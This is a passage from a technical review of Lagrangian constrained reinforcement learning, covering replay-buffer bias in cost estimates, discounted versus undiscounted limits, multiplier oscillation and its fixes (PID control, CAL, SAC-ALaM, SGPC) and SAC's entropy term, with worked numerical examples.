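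With one plain gradient update per step and a step size of $10^{-6}$, $\lambda$ would rise by about 2.6 over the 400,000 steps. If the updates had used the current policy's cost of 10 instead, $\lambda$ would have fallen by up to 4, stopping at zero. The algorithm therefore increases the cost penalty on a policy that already incurs only half the cost the limit allows.

The example assumes that the buffer deletes nothing, which is realistic. SGPC's buffer holds a million transitions, and training lasts only a million steps on four of the eight tasks. CAL's buffer is the same size.

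The average can also underestimate the current policy's cost. If the early policy stayed in safe areas, with a predicted cost of 10, and the new one drives near hazards, with a predicted cost of 40, the average exceeds 20 only after 100,000 new steps. Until then, $\lambda$ falls or stays at zero while the policy breaks the limit.

How much this matters depends on how long the starting state affects what follows. A running robot soon reaches its usual speed from almost any state, so the critic's predictions for old and new states may be similar. A slow robot in the middle of a hazard stays there longer, so the predictions may differ more. The problem also fades once the policy settles, because its own states gradually fill the buffer. CAL's training costs approached the limit on the speed-limited Hopper and PointButton2, so averaging over old states doesn't always prevent an algorithm from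 getting close to the limit. But while the error lasts, it also affects CAL's actor directly, because the algorithm's quadratic penalty uses the same average.

Zhang and colleagues point out a second mismatch, which persists. The limit applies to the cost of an episode from its first state, but most states in a buffer come from later in an episode. The buffer average would therefore differ from the one in the constraint even if the current policy had collected all the data.

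Wu and colleagues measured critic bias using test episodes that begin at initial states, but they do not specify which states they averaged the critic's estimates over. If they used replayed states, this mismatch could account for some of the underestimation they report.

### Discounted predictions and undiscounted limits

The formal constraint limits discounted cost, but benchmark limits usually apply to the plain sum of costs over an episode. For instance, a limit of 25 may mean that the robot can be in a hazard for at most 25 of 1,000 steps. A critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ predicts a much smaller value for the same behaviour.

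The usual conversion assumes that an episode of $T$ steps spreads its cost evenly. A policy exactly at the limit then incurs $d/T$ per step, and its discounted total is

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T}\big(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}\big) = \frac{d\,(1-\gamma^T)}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $d = 25$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the allowed cost per step is 0.025 and the discount weights sum to almost exactly 100, so the converted limit is about 2.5. An algorithm that compared the critic's prediction with 25 would allow a cost of about 250 per episode, ten times the intended limit.

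The units matter only for this comparison, since a larger $\lambda$ makes up for smaller predictions in the actor's loss.

Published algorithms differ in what they compare with the limit:

| Algorithm | Quantity compared with the limit | Limit used | Units agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Average margin per step | 0 | Yes |
| OmniSafe's Lagrangian algorithms | Undiscounted episode cost | Episode limit | Yes |
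| CAL, navigation and pushing tasks | Discounted prediction | 10, converted to 2.46 | Yes, if cost is evenly spread |
| CAL, speed-limit tasks | Discounted prediction | Discounted limit, such as 152 for HalfCheetah | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discounted prediction | Limit defined on discounted cost | Yes |
| SGPC, as published | Discounted prediction | 25, with no conversion described | No |

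The conversion for CAL appears in zifanwu's code, but the equations in the paper compare the critic with $d$ directly. On navigation and pushing tasks, the code converts a limit of 10 over 400 steps. On speed-limit tasks, it leaves the limit unchanged but also discounts the test cost, so the two remain comparable. Zhang and colleagues use the same limits for Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, apart from rounding. CAL's HalfCheetah limit of 152 is a discounted total, and reading it as undiscounted would make it seem about ten times stricter than it is.

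SGPC's results do not fit its published equations. With an unconverted limit of 25, $\lambda$ would keep falling until the policy's cost reached roughly 250 per episode, yet the two SGPC algorithms had average costs between 0 and 15.6 on the eight tasks. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit to 5, the average costs were at most 3.0. Their code builds on OmniSafe, so it may have kept OmniSafe's method of updating $\lambda$ from measured costs.

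An ablation by Liu and colleagues also suggests that SGPC updates $\lambda$ the same way as OmniSafe's SAC-Lag. With the safety guidance removed from the actor's loss, the SAC version of SGPC exactly matched SAC-Lag on Ant, with a reward of 1,331.2 and a cost of 22.1. Two different updates would be very unlikely to produce identical results, although Liu and colleagues may have reused the baseline's run.

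Even a correct conversion can mislead if the cost is unevenly spread. Take three policies that each incur exactly 25 in a 1,000-step episode, and suppose the critic correctly predicts the discounted cost up to the episode's end:

| When the cost occurs | Prediction at the initial state | Average prediction over all the episode's states |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Evenly throughout | 2.5 | 2.3 |
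| 25 steps in the middle | 0.15 | 2.5 |

All three policies are exactly at the limit, so a perfect signal would equal the converted limit of 2.5 in every row. The initial-state prediction is almost nine times too high when the cost comes early and almost zero when it comes in the middle. The average over all states is fairly accurate when the cost comes in the middle but far too low when it comes early, because few states come before it. Measured episode cost is 25 in every row and needs no conversion.

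### Repairs

The most direct way to deal with old states is to leave them out when updating $\lambda$. The critics can still train on the whole buffer, while the $\lambda$ update uses only, say, the latest 10,000 transitions. In the example with predicted costs of 40 and 10, the average would then fall to 20 after about 6,700 new steps instead of 400,000. But 10,000 transitions may come from only ten episodes, so the average depends heavily on which states those episodes happened to visit.

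Zhang and colleagues instead use only initial states. They store the first state of every episode in a separate buffer, the First C Buffer, and average the critic's predictions for the current policy over a batch from it. Because the environment chooses these states, those from early episodes remain as representative as recent ones, provided the way episodes begin stays the same. This method removes both state mismatches, but it relies heavily on the critic, whose prediction at the first state depends on its predictions for all later ones. If the limit is on undiscounted cost, the discounted estimate also gives little weight to costs late in an episode.

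They tested the repair by removing it on two tasks. With the ordinary replay average, the policy stayed far below the limit on Walker2d and went far above it on Swimmer. A plausible explanation for Walker2d is that the robot starts at rest and incurs little speed cost at first, so an average over later states overestimates the policy's cost. That would not explain Swimmer, where the error had the opposite sign. Two tasks are limited evidence, but the opposite errors suggest that no fixed adjustment to the limit would correct the replay average on every task.

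Another approach is to keep the replayed states and correct the critic with measured costs. SGPC computes a centring term

$$\hat{g}_c = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] - \hat{J}_c^{\gamma},$$

where $\hat{J}_c^{\gamma}$ is the average discounted cost of episodes in the current epoch, and subtracts it from every prediction. If the critic predicted 5 too much everywhere, and the two averages covered the same states, this would remove the error exactly.

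The term can also distort correct predictions when the buffer contains old states. In the earlier example, if half the buffer is old states and half is new, the average prediction is 25. If the measured discounted cost is 10, $\hat{g}_c$ is 15, and the correction lowers the predictions from 40 to 25 for old states and from 10 to −5 for new ones. The average now matches the measured cost, but both predictions were right before, and future cost cannot be negative here.

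Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two averages involve different states and different numbers of remaining steps, and call the term a heuristic. They use it only to choose the safer action that SGPC guides the actor toward. The published loss for $\lambda$ does not include it. Adding it there would have little advantage over a simpler method, because the corrected average equals the measured cost by construction, apart from the effect of the guiding action. None of their ablations removes the term, so its contribution to SGPC's results is unknown.

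Zhang and colleagues make a more careful comparison, in which the predicted and observed costs refer to the same states. They run the current policy for a test trajectory and, at each state and action along it, compare the predictions of an ensemble of cost critics with the discounted cost that followed. The average difference determines how many of the lowest or highest predictions to leave out of the critics' Bellman target, which raises or lowers later estimates. The test trajectories require extra environment steps, and on a physical robot they could also cause harm.

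The signs in the published formulas need checking before implementation. With positive coefficients, the formula for $\lambda$ lowers it when predicted cost exceeds the limit, whereas the accompanying text correctly describes an increase. The formula for the ensemble, also with positive coefficients, raises estimates that are already too high.

Keswani and colleagues also use measured costs, but replace the average over recent episodes with the CVaR. Suppose ten recent episodes have costs of 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80, and the limit is 25. The average is 20, which would lower $\lambda$, but the CVaR at level 0.5 is the average of the worst five, 38, which raises it. The update therefore responds to bad episodes that an average would hide, but it is noisier. At level 0.1, the CVaR of these ten episodes would be the single cost of 80, so a strict level needs a longer window, which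 includes episodes from older policies.

For a limit on undiscounted episode cost, measured costs are the safest default if episodes are short enough to supply regular measurements. They are in the same units as the limit, and critic bias cannot make a violation look like compliance. A critic-based estimate is more attractive when episodes are long or the policy changes many times within one, but the critic then needs to be evaluated at suitable states, the limit converted to the critic's scale, and the estimate checked regularly against measured costs.

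## Why the multiplier oscillates, and what steadies it

Even when an algorithm measures cost accurately, its policy may cross the limit again and again during training. The reason lies in how $\lambda$ accumulates. Apart from the clipping at zero, the gradient update gives

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(J_c(\pi_i) - d\big),$$

so $\lambda$ is a running sum of past violations. It rises for as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the violation ends. By then it is too large, and it pushes the policy far below the limit. The sum then shrinks until $\lambda$ is too small, and the policy drifts back over the limit in pursuit of reward.

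### One cycle in numbers

Suppose the cost limit is 25, and the effects of reward and cost on the policy balance at $\lambda = 1$. With a smaller $\lambda$ the policy's cost $C$ rises each round, and with a larger one it falls:

$$C \leftarrow C + 10\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + 0.025\,(C-25)\big]_+ .$$

Starting at the limit with $\lambda = 0$, the first cycle is:

| Round | Cost | $\lambda$ |
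|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 45.6 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 27.3 | 2.02 |
| 7 | 17.0 | 1.82 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 13 | 30.5 | 0.14 |

Cost peaks in round 3, but $\lambda$ peaks in round 6, when the violation is almost over. It stays above 1 for two more rounds, which drives the cost down to 4.6. By round 12 $\lambda$ is back at zero, and the next violation begins.

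The cost averages 24.9 over rounds 1 to 12, just within the limit, although half of the policies from those rounds exceed it. Stopping training in round 3 would give a policy with a cost of 45.6.

Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and $\lambda$ on a simulated four-legged robot. They recognised it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which sets its output from the accumulated error. Most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried showed oscillation or a slow recovery from overshoot.

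A delay in measuring cost makes the swings larger. If $\lambda$ responded to each cost one round late, the first peak in the example would be 55 instead of 45.6. Off-policy algorithms have such a delay when they average cost over recent episodes or over old states in the replay buffer.

The speed example at the start settled down because each extra unit of speed earned less reward than the one before. To show why this matters, Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters, $f$ the negative of the reward and $g$ the cost minus the limit. If $x$ and $\lambda$ change continuously, then

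$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \eta\,g(x)\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda\nabla^2 g,$$

where each dot marks a rate of change over training. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $A$ as friction. The friction comes from curvature in the reward and cost. In the speed example $A = 2$, so swings die out. In the 12-round example there is no curvature, so $A = 0$ and they continue indefinitely.

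Changing the learning rate of $\lambda$ does not add damping. Raising it from 0.025 to 0.1 in the 12-round example halves both the overshoot and the length of the cycle, but the cycle still repeats. Stooke and colleagues also saw cost swings become smaller and faster as the learning rate rose, until they disappeared, but reward fell because $\lambda$ was jumping between extremes. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper behind a widely used set of benchmark tasks, warns that a high learning rate causes excessive oscillation. The two accounts are compatible if the warning refers to swings in $\lambda$, which can be large even while cost looks steady.

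### What the zero-duality-gap theorem promises

The multiplier can keep oscillating even though, in theory, a suitable value exists. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that choosing the best $\lambda$ gives exactly the reward of the best permitted policy. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy whose cost is strictly within the limit.

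The proof describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are linear in these shares, and any mixture of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, so the original problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value.

This is a result about the value of the problem, and it leaves open which policy the algorithm ends up with. Return to the choice between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and an action with neither, under a limit of 0.5. If the policy takes the first action with probability $p$, then at $\lambda = 1$ the Lagrangian is

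$$p - 1\cdot(p - 0.5) = 0.5$$

for every $p$. The value 0.5 is exactly the best permitted reward, so the gap is zero. But $p = 1$ maximises the Lagrangian as well as $p = 0.5$ does, and its cost is twice the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers. In this example the right multiplier is easy to find, but it does not determine the policy.

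Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within an error $\epsilon$, the loss in value is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a multiplier of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 could reduce the discounted reward by up to 2, out of a possible 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use cannot imitate every policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. TD3 and DDPG are an extreme case, because their deterministic policies are as far as possible, by this measure of error, from any policy that spreads its choices over a range of actions.

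Their convergence theorem also assumes that a reinforcement learning algorithm nearly solves the inner problem for each $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes. Even then, it bounds only the value of the Lagrangian problem, not the cost of the last policy. SAC-Lag takes a single actor step between updates of $\lambda$, relies on learned critics and returns its last policy, so the theorem does not guarantee that this policy respects the limit.

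Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid, where the agent could reach its goal over a safe bridge or take a shorter route over an unsafe one. The gap vanished when they solved the inner problem exactly. With one policy-gradient step per round, it shrank more slowly and only to near zero, though the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. The policy was a table with one entry per state and action. When they merged states to make the table coarser, the gap grew, and with the coarsest tables the agent failed to learn the task.

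### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues made $\lambda$ respond to the present violation as well as the accumulated one. Their rule is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$I \leftarrow \big[I + (J_c - d)\big]_+,$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \Big[K_P\,(J_c-d) + K_I\,I + K_D\,\big[J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}}\big]_+\Big]_+ .$$

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are the gains, and $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous cost measurement. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the ordinary gradient update.

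The proportional term falls to zero as soon as the cost reaches the limit, and turns negative once the cost is below it. In the equation of motion, it changes the friction from $A$ to $A + K_P\nabla g\nabla g^\top$. The added part is never negative, so it can damp the swings even where the reward and cost have no curvature. With $K_P = 0.05$ in the 12-round example, the cost peaks at 37.5 instead of 45.6, then dips to 23.7 instead of 4.6. By round 12, the cost is 24.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.98.

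The derivative term responds to rising cost before the limit is reached. In round 12 of the original cycle, cost had risen by 9.2 but was still under the limit, and $\lambda$ was falling to zero. A derivative gain of 0.05 would have added 0.46 to $\lambda$. The term is zero when cost falls, so it does not slow improvements in safety.

The tests used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and smoothed the proportional and derivative terms because the cost measurements were noisy. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation on a four-legged robot task and kept reward high over a wide range of integral gains. On all four tasks tested, it reduced the total violation during training for integral gains below 0.1. In a further test, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

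The right gains depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, $\lambda$ must also be ten times larger to have the same effect, and so must all three gains. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training then followed nearly the same course when they scaled rewards up or down by a factor of 10.

*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary Lagrangian versions of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, the PID version had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the ordinary version.

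A derivative gain that works on one task may be a poor choice on another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied only this gain in PID-controlled PPO. In a task where a car pushes a box, average cost was 35 at a gain of 1, 47 at 0.1, 35 at 0.01 and 121 at 0.001. In a task where the car presses buttons, a gain of 0.1 gave the lowest cost of the three tested, and a gain of 1 gave the highest.

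When the limit is tight and early policies are far above it, the integral term $I$ grows quickly and then takes a long time to shrink. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) limits this build-up by replacing the sum with a weighted average that gives older violations less and less weight. However, the sum can hold $\lambda$ above zero when the current violation is zero, while the average eventually falls to zero along with the violation. With the average, if a task needs $\lambda = 1$ and the proportional and integral gains add up to 0.1, the policy settles at a violation of 10.

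### How sensitive the results are to the multiplier

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the gradient and PID updates with the best fixed $\lambda$ they could find. They tested only PPO, so the study provides no direct evidence about SAC, TD3 or DDPG.

On each of eight tasks they first trained policies with 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, and plotted reward against cost. The best value depended strongly on the task. The slope of the curve also varied within a task, so tightening the limit by the same amount could reduce reward much more at one point than at another. Where the curve is nearly straight, policies with very different costs are almost equally good for one value of $\lambda$, so a small error in $\lambda$ can change the cost a lot, with the two-action example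 as the extreme case.

They then ran all three methods with ten seeds at two cost limits per task. These are the average costs on the four navigation tasks, with values over the limit in bold:

| Task | Limit | Fixed $\lambda$ | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| PointGoal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | **27.5** |
| PointButton | 10 | **11.4** | 7.8 | **15.6** |
| PointPush | 10 | **11.9** | 8.9 | **10.7** |
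| PointCircle | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| PointGoal | 25 | **25.5** | **25.5** | **30.8** |
| PointButton | 25 | 14.1 | **26.7** | 24.9 |
| PointPush | 25 | **28.1** | **25.4** | 20.4 |

The gradient update met every limit of 10 but only one of the four limits of 25. PID control met one limit of 10 and three of 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update is consistently better and that researchers should test several limits. Even the fixed multipliers, chosen after a long search, missed half the limits, though mostly by small margins.

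Their PID results provide little evidence about strong proportional control, because they set both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero. At that setting, a violation of 17 adds only 0.0017 to $\lambda$ through the proportional term. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparison, which are at least 2,500 times larger. Differences in the scaling of rewards and costs may account for part of this gap.

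### PID control in SAC and TD3

The PID rule needs only a cost measurement and a limit, so it can be used with SAC and TD3 without changing their critics or actor losses. But the measurement is harder to obtain than in PPO because the policy keeps changing while the algorithm collects episodes.

Noise is a particular problem for the derivative term. If ten-episode averages have a standard error of 7.7, as in the earlier PointGoal example, the difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation of 10.9. Because the term counts only increases, noise would add about 4.3 times $K_D$ to $\lambda$ on average, even if the true cost never changed. Smoothing reduces this bias but adds delay.

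PID control gave mixed results when Liu and colleagues tested it on eight tasks. Using it in place of the gradient update lowered the final average cost in four of eight comparisons for SAC and five of eight for TD3. They used OmniSafe's default settings, so better PID gains might have helped. Final cost is also an indirect measure of oscillation, since the cost can swing widely during training and still finish under the limit.

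### CAL's augmented Lagrangian

CAL, the algorithm with the ensemble upper bound on cost, changes the actor's objective instead of the update of $\lambda$. Wu and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on the gap between predicted cost and the limit. Writing $\hat{Q}_c$ for the batch average of the upper bound, the actor maximises

$$\hat{Q}_r - \lambda\,(\hat{Q}_c - d) - \frac{c}{2}\,(\hat{Q}_c - d)^2,$$

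where $\hat{Q}_r$ is the predicted reward and $c$ is the strength of the penalty, not the cost of a step. If predicted cost is more than $\lambda/c$ below the limit, the actor maximises reward alone.

In the actor's gradient, this is equivalent to replacing $\lambda$ with an effective multiplier:

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - c\,(d - \hat{Q}_c)\big).$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $c = 10$ and the discounted limit is 2.5. The effective multiplier is 2 when the predicted cost is 2.6, and 0 when it is 2.4. The penalty on the actor therefore increases as soon as the critics predict a violation, and disappears quickly once they predict a cost below the limit, even if $\lambda$ is still high.

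This is close to PID control with $K_P = c$ and no derivative term. $\lambda$ supplies the accumulated violation and $c(\hat{Q}_c - d)$ the present one. The main difference is that CAL estimates the present violation with the critics, so their errors directly affect the actor's update. With $c = 10$, a batch average of $\hat{Q}_c$ that is 0.1 too low reduces the effective multiplier by 1.

The penalty can also identify a single best policy when $\lambda$ alone cannot. At $\lambda = 1$ in the two-action example, every $p$ gave the same value. With the penalty, the objective becomes $0.5 - \frac{c}{2}(p-0.5)^2$ for any $c$ up to 2, and only $p = 0.5$ maximises it. This is still true for larger $c$, although some policies well under the limit then receive no penalty.

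Wu and colleagues explain the steadier training with an energy argument. Their proof defines the energy of the learning process as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\dot\pi\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\lambda^2,$$

which is large when the policy and $\lambda$ are changing quickly. Under the learning rules, this changes at the rate

$$\dot{E} = -\dot\pi^\top A\,\dot\pi,$$

where $A$ is again the friction, now with an extra part $c\,\nabla g\nabla g^\top$ from the penalty. If $c$ is large enough, $A$ is positive in every direction near a local optimum. Energy then falls whenever the policy moves, so the updates become smaller and the swings die out. One equation in the proof has $\lambda$ fall with a violation, which must be a misprint, because the terms cancel only if $\lambda$ rises.

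The argument requires the best policy to lie exactly at the cost limit with a positive multiplier and to satisfy standard curvature conditions. It also requires learning to be continuous and follow exact gradients, whereas real training takes discrete, noisy steps with critics that are still changing. Even under these assumptions, the result applies only near a local optimum, which may be a poor policy, and does not determine how large $c$ has to be.

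The ablation gives more practical support. With $c = 0$, CAL's performance oscillated severely, and both reward and constraint satisfaction suffered. Larger values of $c$ reduced the oscillation but slowed reward growth, and very large values slowed it greatly. These runs all kept the ensemble of cost critics, so they isolate the effect of the penalty in an off-policy algorithm. In a separate comparison on Hopper and PointButton2, CAL oscillated less than a version that dropped the penalty and used a much larger safety margin in the cost estimate.

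The right $c$ varies between tasks. Wu and colleagues used 10 on most of them, 100 on Ant, and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On HalfCheetah, where the discounted limit is 152, a predicted cost of 153 adds 1,000 to the effective multiplier. With a penalty this steep, the actor mainly reduces cost when the prediction is above the limit and mainly pursues reward when it is below.

### SAC-ALaM and a multiplier for every state

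A single $\lambda$ applies the same penalty in an empty corridor as beside a hazard. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a network $\lambda_w(s)$ that outputs a multiplier for each state. Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, tries to keep the predicted future cost from every state below a small tolerance, which is stricter than a CMDP's limit on average cost. The default tolerance is 0.1, which corresponds to about 1 unit of cost over a 1,000-step episode if cost is evenly spread.

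Gradient updates are especially unstable when a network outputs a separate multiplier for each state. Raising the multiplier for one dangerous state changes the network's weights, which also changes the multipliers for similar states that may be safe. Later updates for safe states can then remove the penalty from states that still need it.

SAC-ALaM first computes what the multiplier in each sampled state should become:

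$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_w(s) + \rho\,F(s)\big),$$

where $F(s)$ is the predicted future cost minus the tolerance and $\rho$ is the strength of a quadratic penalty in the actor's loss. It then trains the network to match these dual targets by minimising the squared error. If a state has a multiplier of 0.02, $\rho = 1$ and $F = -0.1$, the target is 0 and not −0.08.

Several features slow the multipliers relative to the policy. The network trains only once every 200 policy steps, with five small gradient steps each time. The penalty strength $\rho$ grows by 1% after an update if violations are still large, up to a maximum of 5. Growing from 1 to 5 would take at least 162 such updates, or about 32,400 policy steps. The algorithm uses the larger of two critics' predictions as its cost estimate.

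Zhang, Yang and colleagues also prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the sequence of policies is optimal and satisfies the constraint. Their result covers the policy itself, unlike Paternain and colleagues' theorem. But the proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, that the algorithm solves each policy problem exactly, and that the networks can represent every function they need. The first assumption generally fails for neural policies.

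In an ablation with five seeds, a version that updated the multiplier network by gradient ascent oscillated more, and ended with worse reward and cost. The reason may be narrower than the comparison suggests. For a state whose target is above zero, the gradient of the squared error is

$$2\,\big(\lambda_w(s) - \lambda_{\text{target}}(s)\big)\nabla_w\lambda_w(s) = -2\rho\,F(s)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(s),$$

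so the first regression step has the same direction as gradient ascent. The methods differ when the target is clipped at zero, or when the algorithm holds the targets fixed over several steps. The published loss does not make clear whether the targets stay fixed during the five steps. Anyone implementing SAC-ALaM should fix them, as the theory requires.

Across the eight tasks in the main experiments, SAC-ALaM had steadier learning curves than both SAC-Lag and a SAC version with a gradient-updated multiplier network. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier also reduced the oscillation, but often lowered reward. The learned multipliers varied plausibly with speed. At higher speeds they rose around obstacles, where the robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, where a faster robot leaves sooner.

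### SGPC and a second multiplier that never falls

Liu and colleagues trace oscillation to the fall in $\lambda$ once the policy becomes safe, after which the reward objective can push the policy back over the cost limit. They also suspect that reward critics trained mostly on unsafe behaviour are unreliable when the policy first becomes safe. Their method, SGPC, adds a second source of pressure towards safety that remains after $\lambda$ has fallen.

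SGPC's search for a safer action near the actor's action $a$ compares 15 random changes on speed-limit tasks, or 63 on navigation tasks, with leaving $a$ as it is. It selects the change $\Delta a$ with the lowest score

$$0.1\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1 + \big[Q_c(s,a+\Delta a) - d\big]_+,$$

where $\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes in all action dimensions and the centring correction to $Q_c$ is left out. Suppose the limit is 25 and the current action has a predicted cost of 30, for a score of 5. If a change of 0.12 lowers the predicted cost to 24, its score is 0.012, and $a + \Delta a$ becomes the reference action. If the current action already has a predicted cost within the limit, its score is zero and it stays as it is.

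Half of the actor's loss is the usual Lagrangian loss. The other half evaluates the critics at the reference action and adds $\mu\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1$, which pulls the actor's own action toward the reference. The second multiplier $\mu$ follows

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta_\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1\big].$$

The added quantity is never negative, so $\mu$ can only rise or stay the same. When the search finds no better action, the pull disappears but $\mu$ keeps its value. If the policy later becomes unsafe, the pull returns at full strength. SGPC uses the reference only in training, and the robot always executes the actor's own action.

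A multiplier that never falls can make the policy too cautious. A CMDP limits average cost, so even the best policy may have a predicted cost above the limit in some states. SGPC raises $\mu$ in response to each of those states. Liu and colleagues prove that their problem has the same solution as the original only if the original solution already needs no corrections. Such caution may partly explain why SGPC's final costs were often far below the limit of 25.

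Their ablations removed one part of the actor's loss at a time. The table gives average rewards, with average costs in brackets:

| Version | Ant | Walker2d | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, full SGPC | 2,886 (7.0) | 2,831 (1.5) | 25.6 (12.6) |
| SAC, no guided half | 1,331 (22.1) | 917 (26.4) | 20.5 (22.4) |
| SAC, no ordinary half | 2,262 (1.5) | 2,869 (51.3) | 20.2 (13.0) |
| SAC, no pull toward the reference | 1,580 (15.5) | 861 (14.0) | 20.5 (20.0) |
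| TD3, full SGPC | 2,201 (5.0) | 2,851 (11.7) | 23.3 (9.6) |
| TD3, no guided half | 2,544 (20.3) | 2,655 (12.4) | 23.5 (24.1) |
| TD3, no ordinary half | 1,815 (50.6) | 2,749 (17.2) | 23.2 (11.7) |
| TD3, no pull toward the reference | 903 (30.2) | 2,815 (27.6) | 23.3 (26.1) |

Removing the pull raised cost in all six comparisons, so evaluating the critics at a safer action is not enough by itself. The ordinary half of the loss also matters, since without it cost rose to about 51 on Walker2d with SAC and on Ant with TD3. No version let $\mu$ decrease, so the ablations do not show whether a multiplier that never falls works better than one that can.

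The size of the random changes made little difference. With standard deviations of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, average costs stayed at or below 14 on all three tasks in that test. The number of candidate actions had a less predictable effect. For SAC on Hopper, average cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. A larger search should find safer references, so the jump at 64 more likely came from one or two bad training runs among the five seeds than from the setting itself.

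## How SAC's entropy term interacts with the cost multiplier

SAC-Lag adjusts the cost multiplier $\lambda$ and the temperature $\alpha$ at the same time. It raises $\lambda$ when the policy's expected cost exceeds its limit, and $\alpha$ when the policy's entropy falls below its target. Random actions often incur cost, so the two adjustments can work against each other. Most of the consequences are easy to derive from a small example, but few experiments have tested them directly.

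### Where the two multipliers meet

SAC-Lag's actor loss includes an entropy term, $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and a cost term, $\lambda\,Q_\psi(s,a)$, where $\alpha$ is the entropy weight and $\lambda$ is the cost multiplier. Ha and colleagues omit the entropy term from their published loss, and Liu and colleagues give one formula without it for both SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, so a reader could easily miss the interaction.

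The temperature also affects the reward critic, which, unlike the cost critic, includes an entropy term. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) explains that SAC's Q-value includes the policy's entropy at future states, while its entropy at the current state enters only in the actor update. The reward critic therefore assigns higher values to actions that lead to states where the policy can stay random.

Keeping entropy out of the cost critic matters whenever the algorithm compares that critic's predictions with a limit. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) includes entropy in the constraint critic's target during a pre-training phase, when the agent learns only to satisfy the constraint. In one of the paper's tasks, the constraint value has to stay above −40. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and the entropy were at its target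 of −2, the entropy term would lower the critic's prediction by about 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The constraint would look much harder to meet at the start of the next phase, until further training removed the entropy term's effect from the critic's predictions.

Unlike a new $\lambda$, a new $\alpha$ forces the reward critic to relearn its values. Suppose $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 on HalfCheetah, where the default entropy target is −6. If the entropy stays at the target, the correct reward prediction falls by about $0.1 \times 6 \times 99 \approx 59$ in every state. A uniform shift wouldn't affect the actor, but a network is unlikely to learn the shift equally fast everywhere. A change in $\lambda$ can therefore disturb the reward critic indirectly if it changes $\alpha$.

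### A worked example with one state

In a simple example, the task has one state and one step. The action $a$ is a real number, the reward is $a$, the cost is $a^2$ and the cost limit is 0.25. The policy is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it omits SAC's squashing of actions into a fixed range. Its average reward is $m$, and its average cost is $m^2 + \sigma^2$.

The entropy of a Gaussian is $\log\sigma + 1.42$, so an entropy target is a lower limit on $\sigma$. Noise adds cost here and brings no reward, so the best policy keeps $\sigma$ exactly at that floor. It then raises $m$ until the cost reaches the limit:

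$$m = \sqrt{0.25 - \sigma^2}.$$

The multipliers follow from the Lagrangian, where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the entropy target:

$$m + \alpha\,(\log\sigma + 1.42 - \bar{\mathcal{H}}) - \lambda\,(m^2 + \sigma^2 - 0.25).$$

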